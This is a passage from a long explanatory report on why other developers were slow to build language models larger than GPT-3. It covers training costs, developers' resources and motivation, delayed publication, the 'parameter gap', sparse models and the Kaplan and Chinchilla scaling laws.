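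Estimates of staff costs differ much more. Rethink Priorities calculates that the average project to build a model like GPT-3 spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. Cottier and colleagues, looking at GPT-3, OPT-175B and two later models, find that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. This later study counts shares given to employees as well as salaries, and its hardware costs are lower because they are amortised. It is probably the better guide for a company that already owns its chips, and it suggests that experienced staff were a larger expense than the usual focus on chips implies.

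### Who could afford it

Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $28 billion on research and development in 2020, and Microsoft spent about $19 billion in its 2020 financial year. All of GPT-3's computing, including experiments, would have cost less than one day of either company's spending or, at the top of the estimated range ($130 million), about two days of Alphabet's and two and a half of Microsoft's. Both companies also had many of the chips already, so using them for a model like GPT-3 would mostly have meant giving up other work. The spending figures don't show whether they were willing to do that.

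These sums mattered much more to AI21 Labs, the startup behind Jurassic-1, which had raised some tens of millions of dollars. Spending GPT-3's estimated $49 million could have used up all of that money. The $6 million Meta needed for OPT-175B would have been a large but possible investment. At the same cost per operation, a model with Megatron-Turing NLG's compute would have cost about $16 million with experiments, a great deal for a company that still had to turn the model into a product. This may be one reason AI21 Labs stopped at 178 billion parameters. Waiting a year for cheaper computing could make an otherwise impossible project possible for a startup.

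Experience could make up for some of the missing money. Rethink Priorities estimates that with a computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, because a team would need cheap access to chips, very high utilisation of them and almost no failed attempts. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it. These budget estimates come from a simple model and have wide intervals, $0.5 million to $5 million for the first and $3 million to $30 million for the second.

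Rethink Priorities is 85 percent confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. It concludes that access to computing was the main obstacle overall, followed by expertise, but not for DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratories, which already had the chips and engineers they needed.

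## Did developers lack the means or the will?

Most organisations did not have enough chips, money or experienced engineers to build a model like GPT-3. The few that had all three could have started sooner, and they seem to have waited mainly because they did not expect very large language models to be worth the effort. DeepMind is a partial exception. It was already working on large language models when OpenAI published GPT-3, but it then held Gopher back, which added about seven months to the wait for an announcement.

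### The argument that rivals lacked conviction

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals could have built models larger than GPT-3 but did not believe in the idea behind it. The idea is that a simple neural network becomes more intelligent, and gains abilities nobody designed into it, when developers make it larger and train it on more data. Branwen had thought that further growth might be hard to justify once models reached about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised that GPT-3 was still improving at 175 billion.

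Branwen wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory, had the hardware, budgets and people, but "they lack a vision". Branwen thought Google Brain was too practical and built large sparse models such as GShard mostly for products like Google Translate. In this account, DeepMind cared about computing power but thought human-level AI would need many separate algorithms, roughly one for each part of the brain, which researchers would have to invent one at a time. It would spend heavily on a method that had already worked, as it did with its game-playing systems AlphaZero and AlphaStar, but would not stake the company on one simple design.

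OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it had little chance of winning by DeepMind's method. Branwen argues that this made a bet on size attractive, because OpenAI had little to lose if the bet failed. He also quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who said that large neural networks had needed data, computing power and "conviction". Sutskever had an obvious interest in crediting OpenAI's success to conviction, but Google was not short of data or computing power.

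Events only partly supported this argument. In an update dated 26 October 2020, Branwen noted that no dense model since GPT-3 had passed the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG. DeepMind began training Gopher the following month, so Branwen had at least partly misjudged it. Branwen also suggested watching whether organisations outside a list of "usual suspects", including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Facebook, would take up scaling, and doubted that many would. By the end of 2021, five companies outside that list (Huawei, NAVER, AI21 Labs, Inspur and Baidu) had announced dense models larger than GPT-3.

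However, none of those five models reached 1.5 times GPT-3's size. In a later comment, Branwen described what had happened as imitation and catching up. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Branwen again attributed the absence of any attempt at another such jump to a lack of belief. But belief would not have been enough, because training a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters on the same amount of text would have taken about four years on the cluster that trained GPT-3. Branwen's argument is much more convincing for a model two or three times GPT-3's size, which several companies had the chips to train in a few weeks.

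### What the followers' projects show

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities also examined what had slowed or helped the developers that followed OpenAI. It covers nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier built a database from papers and other public sources, and consulted about 30 experts by interview or email, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. The research took roughly 500 hours.

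Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's estimates could be wrong by a factor of several, that the cases are few and all of one kind, and that many of the conclusions depend more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The study also covers only models that somebody built or tried to build. If a company considered a larger model and decided against it, outsiders would usually never know, so the study probably misses much of the evidence about a lack of will.

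The volunteer group EleutherAI is the clearest example of a developer held back by a lack of computing power, which Cottier found to be the main obstacle overall. Its founding goal was to replicate GPT-3, so it did not lack the will. It began with free access to Google's chips, which was not enough, and then got free GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted someone to test its new hardware. Even then, it could train only a 20-billion-parameter model. Sid Black, the main contributor, estimated a roughly 40 to 50 percent chance that the group could have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs.

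Rethink Priorities also ranks the things that helped, putting publicity about what GPT-3 could do first, donated computing power second, and free software for training large models third. The importance of publicity suggests that some developers didn't already want to build such a model, so a shortage of chips was not the only obstacle. OpenAI's paper attracted little attention at first. Interest rose sharply only when people with access to GPT-3 began posting examples of its work on Twitter in the summer of 2020.

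DeepMind and Google were the exceptions. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and improve so predictably with size.

The order in which developers finished supports this distinction. The table gives completion dates for five models at least as large as GPT-3 and for EleutherAI's smaller model. The dates for Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM are Cottier's estimates.

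| Developer | Model | Parameters (billion) | Training finished | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Gopher | 280 | December 2020 | about 7 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | 178 | about June 2021 | 12 to 13 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | about July 2021 | 13 to 14 |
| Google | PaLM | 540 | about November 2021 | 17 to 18 |
| Meta | OPT-175B | 175 | January 2022 | 19 |
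| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | January 2022 | 20 |

Google and Meta had far more resources than AI21 Labs, a startup for which the project was a huge investment, yet they finished several months after it. Resources determined which companies could take part at all. Among those that could afford such a model, the order in which they finished seems to have depended more on how much each company wanted one.

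Meta (then still called Facebook) is the clearest example. Its project to replicate GPT-3 took about eleven weeks and ended in early January 2022, so it must have begun in about October 2021, between 16 and 17 months after GPT-3. That gap was more than five times as long as the project itself. Meta may have been waiting for better chips and software for some of that time, since Nvidia's A100s and the improved Megatron-LM both became available in those months. But Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of published training code delayed Meta by only about two weeks, with a 90 percent interval of one to six weeks. Branwen called Facebook's AI laboratory "uninterested" in 2020, and that seems to have been true for more than a year.

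Microsoft is harder to judge. It held the size record before GPT-3, so it needed little persuading that large models were worth building. But it also supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, and its stake in OpenAI's work gave it less reason to hurry with a rival model. Cottier doubts that Microsoft and Nvidia would have built a model as large as 530 billion parameters if GPT-3 had been a disappointment.

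### DeepMind and Google

Work on what became Gopher began before OpenAI published GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher and the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind started scaling up language models soon afterwards. The purpose was safety research, including methods in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

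DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after GPT-3's announcement, but it had some of the staff and plans in place beforehand. Counting from Irving's move, the project took up to 14 months. A rival starting from scratch in May 2020 might well have needed longer than seven months, particularly with the software then available. Cottier also regards DeepMind's speed as unusual and warns against generalising from it.

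Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, the same month that Irving moved. If so, DeepMind finished its larger model about 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3, twice as long as the wait measured from GPT-3's announcement.

DeepMind may have spent much of the last stretch before training preparing the text. Rae and colleagues date their collection of 2.35 billion documents to November 2020, the month DeepMind began training Gopher. Gopher was about 40 times the size of the next largest of their six models, which has 7.1 billion parameters. A step that large suggests DeepMind strongly trusted the predicted benefits of scale. Rae and colleagues write that GPT-3 had shown these benefits "in practice", which fits Irving's account that the project already existed but gained support once OpenAI had taken the risk.

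Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. If six months is right, then without that knowledge Gopher would have finished training in about June 2021 and PaLM in about May 2022. The interval ranges from a negligible effect to one longer than the whole wait for Megatron-Turing NLG. Cottier could not tell whether the effect came from the GPT-3 paper, the later publicity or private knowledge of OpenAI's work before publication.

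Google Research, the part of Google that included Google Brain, moved more slowly. Iulia Turc, a former engineer there, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to match GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but was unsure whether doing so would have been a priority. By September 2021, Google had trained a dense language model with 137 billion parameters, still smaller than GPT-3. Cottier estimates that it finished PaLM about two months later, about eleven months after DeepMind finished Gopher.

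DeepMind and Google Research had the same parent company, and DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's chips in a Google data centre. If DeepMind could get enough chips in late 2020, a shortage is unlikely to be why Google Research didn't train a similar model. But PaLM took five times as much compute as Gopher, and Google Research may have preferred to wait for the new chips and build something much larger.

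Google also had less use for such a model than OpenAI did. Turc said the company was very sceptical of putting text-generating models even into its internal products, and that managers were genuinely worried about misuse. A company that does not intend to sell or even use a model has little reason to hurry to build one. Branwen had noted the same preference for usable products, although fear of misuse is a different motive from disbelief in scaling.

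David Luan offered another explanation in the podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024). Luan was about the 30th person to join OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models. Summify's automatic summary of the episode attributes Google's difficulties to the way it divided computing power internally, through a "Brain Credit Marketplace". The name suggests that researchers received credits to spend on chips. If so, a project like GPT-3 would have needed many researchers to give up their own experiments.

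On this account, Google had the chips, and some of its researchers may have wanted a larger model, but nobody could bring enough chips together to train one. A short summary is weak evidence for how Google worked, but the problem is familiar. Branwen points out that the American government's Summit, then one of the fastest computers in the world, was powerful enough for ambitious AI research, but its owners had other priorities and ran mostly scientific projects on it. A company's total number of chips is therefore a misleading measure of how many were available for one model.

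### Why OpenAI itself waited

OpenAI's record fits poorly with the view that belief in scaling was what mattered. OpenAI believed in scaling at least as strongly as any other developer, yet it announced nothing larger than GPT-3 for almost three years. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about 34 months after Cottier's date for the end of GPT-3's training.

Hardware explains part of the delay, because a model as demanding as GPT-4 couldn't be trained until more and better chips were available. But the cluster that trained GPT-3 could have trained a model that required as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG in about 40 days, so OpenAI could probably have trained a model two or three times the size of GPT-3 in 2020 or 2021 if it had wanted to.

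Several things may explain why OpenAI did not soon follow GPT-3 with a larger model. A model two or three times the size might have seemed too small an improvement to justify the work. From mid-2020 OpenAI was also turning GPT-3 into a paid service, and Branwen later complained that the company was "resting on its laurels" as it became a software business. Several of the people who had made GPT-3 left to found Anthropic, a rival developer. Those who stayed built other systems, including DALL-E, which makes pictures from descriptions, and Codex, which writes computer code. OpenAI also had no public competition to respond to, since no rival announced a much larger model until October 2021.

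OpenAI has not said which of these mattered most, and it may have trained larger models that it never announced. It used much more compute on its next major model, which suggests that it still believed in scaling. Even a developer that believes in scaling may do best to wait years before building a larger model.

### Models kept back from publication

Developers also delayed announcing models they had already built. Cottier, of Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. These figures exclude the time needed to test the models and write the papers. For GPT-3, Cottier allowed about three months for that work, out of the seven between the estimated end of training and publication.

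The delays seem to have been partly deliberate attempts to slow the spread of powerful models. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out", and that OpenAI had delayed the paper. The same person described the strain of waiting while a rival might publish first. DeepMind seems to have had similar concerns, and it waited much longer. By Cottier's completion dates, DeepMind announced its model twelve months after finishing it, compared with about three months for Microsoft and Nvidia, four for Meta and about five for Google.

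If DeepMind had published Gopher nine months sooner, in about March 2021, outsiders would have waited a little over nine months after GPT-3 for the announcement of a model 1.5 times its size, instead of sixteen. That difference is larger than the three and a half months for which companies using Nvidia's chips lacked good public software. The delay in publishing had nothing to do with the means or the will to build a larger model, since DeepMind had shown both. Earlier publication would not have changed the wait for a model twice GPT-3's size.

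Secrecy may have slowed the other developers too. Cottier thinks both delays probably held back the spread of similar models significantly, but did not estimate by how much. If publicity was what most helped GPT-3's followers, an announcement in March 2021 showing that a second laboratory had made scaling work could have persuaded companies like Meta to start sooner.

### Why so many models were just above GPT-3's size

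The sizes of later models are further evidence of what their developers wanted. By July 2022, ten dense models of at least GPT-3's size had followed it. Eight had between 175 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the other two, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, had 530 billion and 540 billion. Meta matched GPT-3's size on purpose, and the open model BLOOM, at 176 billion, was almost identical. The other six in that range had no such reason to be so close to GPT-3's size.

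Developers seem more likely to have been trying to beat GPT-3's published parameter count than building the largest models they could afford, because their models varied much less in size than their budgets did. AI21 Labs, which had raised tens of millions of dollars, built a model with 178 billion parameters. Baidu and DeepMind's parent company were among the largest technology companies in the world, yet Baidu's model had 260 billion parameters and DeepMind's had 280 billion.

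Some developers seem to have trained their models less so that they could make them larger, since Yuan 1.0 and possibly PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but took less compute to train. A developer with limited compute and no interest in the size record could have trained a smaller model for longer. However, researchers at the time generally thought that a larger model was the best use of extra compute, so these developers could also have been trying to get the best performance.

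The clustering of model sizes around GPT-3's suggests that GPT-3 made the richer companies willing to match or slightly exceed its size, but not to go much further.

Few developers built models that were larger than the earlier record but well short of GPT-3's size. Villalobos and colleagues call the scarcity of models between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters the "parameter gap". To test whether chance could explain it, they simulated 10,000 sets of models whose sizes followed a steady trend with random variation, and recorded the widest gap in each set. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, or 2 percent when they looked only at language models. The 2 percent figure is still low, but it is weaker evidence against chance because the gap had been noticed before it was tested.

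The gap was never completely empty. Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter model, and other developers made models of similar size as smaller versions of larger ones, which Villalobos and colleagues left out because they counted only the largest model in each paper. They considered five explanations for why so few projects aimed for the middle:

- **Special hardware.** Derek Jones (not the Jones of the overhang essay), who first noticed the gap, suggested that above about 50 billion parameters it becomes cheaper to use a specially configured supercomputer than ordinary cloud servers. But developers trained most models on both sides of the gap on chips that anyone could rent.
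- **Training on several servers.** A single server can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that, developers have to split the model across servers, which takes a lot of engineering whether the model has 30 billion parameters or 100 billion. Having paid that cost, they may as well build something much larger. But the developers whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not describe this as a major reason for their choices.
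- **Running the finished model.** One GPU can run a 20-billion-parameter model but not one twice as large. EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta, however, also wanted researchers to use its model, and OPT-175B needs 16 GPUs.
- **Unequal resources.** Rich companies could afford very large models and everyone else had to build small ones. This cannot explain why the rich companies, which also published many models below the gap, built almost nothing inside it.
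- **Competition with GPT-3.** Anyone who wanted the best language model had to build one larger than GPT-3 or find a better method. A 40-billion-parameter model would have cost a lot and still lost.

Villalobos and colleagues think the last explanation, competition, has the most support. Most of the models above the gap were notable for setting records in generating text, usually in English or Chinese. Those below it were more varied, and included new training methods, models for Arabic and Japanese, and work by volunteer groups. One objection is that other large jumps should have left gaps too, yet none followed Word2vec, an earlier language system that was also about ten times the size of its predecessors. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 differed because it was much more expensive and because researchers had come to trust scaling laws. They could not rule out the two explanations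 based on splitting a model across chips, and they are not confident that competition explains the whole gap.

If competition is the main explanation, GPT-3 affected both the means and the will of other developers. Before May 2020, a company could set a record with 20 billion or 30 billion parameters. Afterwards it needed more than 175 billion, which was too expensive for many developers that could have managed the smaller model. Villalobos and colleagues expect any sudden jump in size by a rich developer to make poorer rivals give up and richer ones spend more. A company that built nothing in 2021 may therefore have been able and willing to build a larger model than it already had, but not one large enough to compete.

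## Why did parameter count stop being the main measure of size?

Around 2020 and 2021, most developers of large dense models trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens, so a model's parameter count was also a fair guide to its training computation and capability. Sparse models weakened that link, because developers could add parameters to them with almost no extra computation per token. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that a dense model could outperform one four times its size if it was trained on more text. That finding came too late to explain the wait after GPT-3, but it helps explain why no developer is known to have trained a dense model much larger than PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

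### How a sparse model chooses its experts

Each layer of a standard language model has an attention step and a feedforward step, and the feedforward step contains about two thirds of the layer's parameters. A sparse model has alternative versions of the feedforward step, called experts, in some or all of its layers.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe how Google's Switch Transformer chooses among them. The router stores a list of numbers for every expert. It multiplies each list by the numbers that stand for the token, which gives every expert a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

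probability of expert i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all experts

In earlier designs, the router sent each token to the two or more experts with the highest probabilities and added up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. Because the weights affect the prediction, training can adjust the router with the rest of the model. Shazeer and colleagues thought in 2017 that a router could learn only by comparing at least two experts on each token. Fedus and colleagues later found that one expert per token was enough, and faster.

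A router can also send too many tokens to the same expert. Each expert has room for a fixed number of tokens:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With a million tokens, 2,048 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process about 610 tokens. Any tokens beyond that skip the experts and pass to the next layer unchanged. Fedus and colleagues kept the share of tokens that did this below about 1 percent by adding to the training loss a small penalty that is lowest when the router spreads tokens evenly.

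The experts are on different chips, so a developer can add parameters by adding chips and experts while the arithmetic per token stays the same. This arrangement requires extra communication, because the system has to send each token to the chip that holds its expert, and enough memory for all the experts, including those a given token does not use.

### Switch Transformer and GLaM compared with GPT-3

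The largest Switch Transformer has 2,048 experts in every layer and uses one per token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Google model that has 64 experts in every other layer and uses two per token. The table compares both with GPT-3 and GShard.

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Used per token (billion) | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 3.1 |
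| GShard | 600 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,571 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GLaM | 1,200 | 97 | 3.5 |

The compute figures for GShard and Switch Transformer come from Patterson and colleagues, who based them on measured chip speeds. Their figure for Switch Transformer looks too high for 1.5 billion active parameters, since the usual approximation would imply more than 9 trillion training tokens. It may include work that the approximation leaves out. Even so, it is only about a quarter of GPT-3's total. For GLaM, the approximation gives:

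6 × 96.6 billion × 600 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Switch Transformer's results suggest that it was much less capable than its parameter count implies. Fedus and colleagues compared it with T5, Google's dense 11-billion-parameter model, which does seven times as much computation on each passage. After 500,000 training steps, Switch Transformer's loss was 1.043 and T5's was 1.095. Extrapolating from T5 and a smaller version of it suggests that a dense model would need a little under 20 billion parameters to match Switch Transformer. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two models, and it is probably somewhat low because T5 trained on an easier version of the text. Still, it is only about a tenth of GPT-3's parameter count, although Switch Transformer has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3.

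GLaM is a much stronger candidate for GPT-3's successor. On 29 language tests, it averaged 62.7 to GPT-3's 56.9 when given no examples, and 68.1 to 65.2 when given a few.

Du and colleagues emphasise that training GLaM took about a third of the electricity used for GPT-3. GLaM used slightly more computation in total, so the saving in electricity must have come mainly from Google's newer chips and software. An earlier checkpoint is better evidence of what sparsity contributed. It was trained on 280 billion tokens with about half of GPT-3's compute, and it was already well ahead of GPT-3 in four of six test settings. But GLaM was also trained on different text, and Du and colleagues found that careful filtering improved their models. They also trained dense and sparse models on the same text, and at larger sizes the sparse ones did better for the same computation per token.

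### Should sparse models count as successors?

Forecasters usually leave out sparse models because a developer can raise the total parameter count with little extra compute by adding experts, so a forecast of that total is a poor guide to the model's cost or abilities. The stricter Metaculus question about 100 trillion parameters, for example, counts only dense models.

Fedus and colleagues make the case for counting parameters, arguing that increasing their number is worthwhile regardless of the amount of computation. One of their smaller sparse models has 7.4 billion parameters but does the same computation per token as a dense model with 223 million. It scored 81.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the dense model scored 74.6. The difference suggests that the extra parameters were useful.

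A sparse model's extra parameters seem to improve factual recall more than reasoning. A 395-billion-parameter Switch Transformer, which does as much computation per token as T5, scored 47.5 on a trivia test where the previous best comparable result was 42.9. On SuperGLUE it scored 87.5, slightly below T5's 89.3, although it had trained on half as much text. Adding experts also has diminishing returns. So adding parameters to a sparse model improves it much less than adding the same number to a dense model.

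GLaM was larger and better than GPT-3, but it came two months after Megatron-Turing NLG, so counting it would not shorten the wait. Counting GShard or Switch Transformer would shorten it, but both took far less compute to train than GPT-3.

### The advice to build larger models

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI offered a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens. They had found that a model's loss falls smoothly as developers increase its parameters, training text or compute. For a given amount of compute, they estimated that the best split changes as:

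parameters ∝ compute^0.73 and tokens ∝ compute^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should build a model with 5.4 times as many parameters and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it is better to train a very large model and stop well before it has finished improving.

They also gave a formula for the amount of text. With compute measured in petaflop/s-days, and assuming the batch size they recommended, it becomes:

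tokens ≈ 40 billion × (compute / 2)^0.26

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. For that much compute, the formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives 280 billion training tokens, and OpenAI used 300 billion. The close match is probably not a coincidence, since several people worked on both that paper and the GPT-3 paper.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

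- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each one, and looked for the size at which the loss was lowest. A model that was too small could not learn enough, while one that was too large saw too little text.
- They fitted a formula to all the results, loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the amount of text grow.

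The exponents for parameters were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and those for tokens were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their rule against Kaplan and colleagues' older one on a small scale. For 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, the older rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the new one about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

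Chinchilla, the large-scale test, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two compute budgets as equal, though by the usual approximation Chinchilla's was about 17 percent larger.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
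| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score was higher than the 63.4 percent that forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on most of the tests used to evaluate both models.

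The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher isn't perfectly controlled. For Chinchilla, DeepMind used an improved version of the Adam training method and kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters, which it hadn't done for Gopher. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of text prediction. They also had only these two training runs at this scale. But the result matched what they had predicted from small-scale experiments, so the other changes probably don't explain most of the difference.

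### Dividing GPT-3's compute again

The new rule is often shortened to 20 tokens per parameter, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Putting that into the usual approximation gives:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

For the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the best model would then have about 51 billion parameters and be trained on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times that size and was trained on less than a third as much text.

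The next table makes the same calculation for later models. Each entry gives parameters and then tokens, in billions.

| Model | As trained | Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 / 300 | 190 / 280 | 51 / 1,000 |
| Gopher | 280 / 300 | 260 / 320 | 65 / 1,300 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 / 270 | 390 / 370 | 85 / 1,700 |
| PaLM | 540 / 780 | 870 / 480 | 145 / 2,900 |

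GPT-3 and Gopher are close to the older rule, even though Kaplan and colleagues had tested nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG was too large even by that rule, which fits the earlier evidence that some developers were trying to set a size record. Google had already moved partway towards using more text with PaLM, although it probably finished training the model before DeepMind published.

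Cottier used Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula to estimate that a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it were trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, using a third of GPT-3's compute. That parameter count is probably too low, because the formula contained an error.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered the problem when they tried to repeat the fit using 240 data points recovered from a published graph. The original uncertainty range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that a setting had made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding in the published constants added to the error. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, were close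 to 20.

With the corrected constants, the exponent rises to 0.51 and the best ratio returns to about 20 tokens per parameter. Repeating Cottier's calculation with them gives a model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on about 780 billion tokens using around 60 percent of GPT-3's compute. By this estimate, GPT-3's design wasted about 40 percent of its compute rather than two thirds.

### Why the two rules disagreed

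Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers gradually lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and every amount of training text. A model measured partway through its schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends there, which can distort comparisons between short and long training. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the models in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million parameters.

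*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, offers a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding table out of their parameter counts. This hardly matters for GPT-3, but in a small model the table can be half of the total. If a model grows from 20 million parameters to 200 million, the count without the table goes from about 10 million to 175 million, so the model seems to have grown more than 17-fold instead of tenfold. A study of small models that counts this way will overestimate how fast the best model size grows with compute.

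To test this, Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embedding table from the parameter counts and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The simulation gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with the table included and 0.74 without it. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested. All five models had fewer than 5 million parameters, so these experiments are weak evidence about large models. The simulation is more convincing because it reproduces the older result from the newer data.

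Later research mostly supports the newer rule. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same equal growth in diffusion language models, which generate text by a different method. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested both formulas on ratios of text to parameters that were not used to fit them, and the average R² was 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues' formula and 0.78 for Chinchilla's. But the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both formulas and usually predicts better than Chinchilla's.

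### What the new rule can explain

Hoffmann and colleagues published their result five months after Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, and fifteen months after DeepMind finished training Gopher. DeepMind must have known the result somewhat earlier, but it can't have led other companies to hold back in 2020 or 2021. The advice available to everyone at that time was to make models larger, which probably shortened the wait for a model substantially larger than GPT-3.

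If developers had known the new rule in May 2020, the wait for a larger dense model might have been much longer. A model with 1.5 times GPT-3's parameters would have been the best use of compute only for a developer with about 26 times GPT-3's training compute. No developer announced a model trained with that much compute until GPT-4.

The rule has more to say about what happened after PaLM. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated what it would take to make very large dense models worthwhile:

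| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of PaLM's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 50 |

The cluster that trained PaLM in 50 days would have needed almost two years to train the 520-billion-parameter model and nearly seven to train the trillion-parameter one. Even GPT-4's estimated compute would justify a dense model of only about 420 billion parameters, fewer than PaLM has. A company could still have built a larger model, but it would have expected better results from using the same compute to train a smaller one on more text.

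Enough good text would also have been hard to find. GLaM's whole training dataset was 1.6 trillion tokens, and Google had filtered its web pages from roughly 7 trillion tokens down to 143 billion. DeepMind had to repeat some of its text to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

DeepMind's new rule does not fully explain the plateau. Dense models had stopped growing between Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, before anyone outside DeepMind could have read about the rule. Developers who still wanted more parameters could also use sparse models.

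Smaller models also take less computation to run, which gave developers another reason to keep them small. By the corrected formula, a dense model with about 120 billion parameters could match PaLM's loss with 58 percent of the training compute PaLM used, and would need little more than a fifth of the computation to generate each token. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterward. If a model will have many users, it can be worth training a still smaller one on far more text than this ratio implies, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes developers doing this deliberately.

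## How long have the waits been since GPT-4?

The first model announced with at least twice GPT-4's estimated training compute was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, 8.7 months after GPT-4. The first with at least ten times GPT-4's compute was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, after 23 months. The same increases took 16.4 and 33.5 months after GPT-3. The waits since GPT-4 look much shorter, but the compute estimates are rough, and part of the difference comes from OpenAI's seven-month delay in announcing GPT-4. As of September 2026, no model was publicly known to have twice Grok 3's compute, but developers may simply have stopped publishing enough information to identify one.

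### Estimating compute without published sizes

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count, and most leading developers have since stopped publishing theirs, so outsiders can't check whether a new model has 1.5 times the parameters of an earlier one. They can still roughly estimate training compute, as Epoch AI has done for many models.

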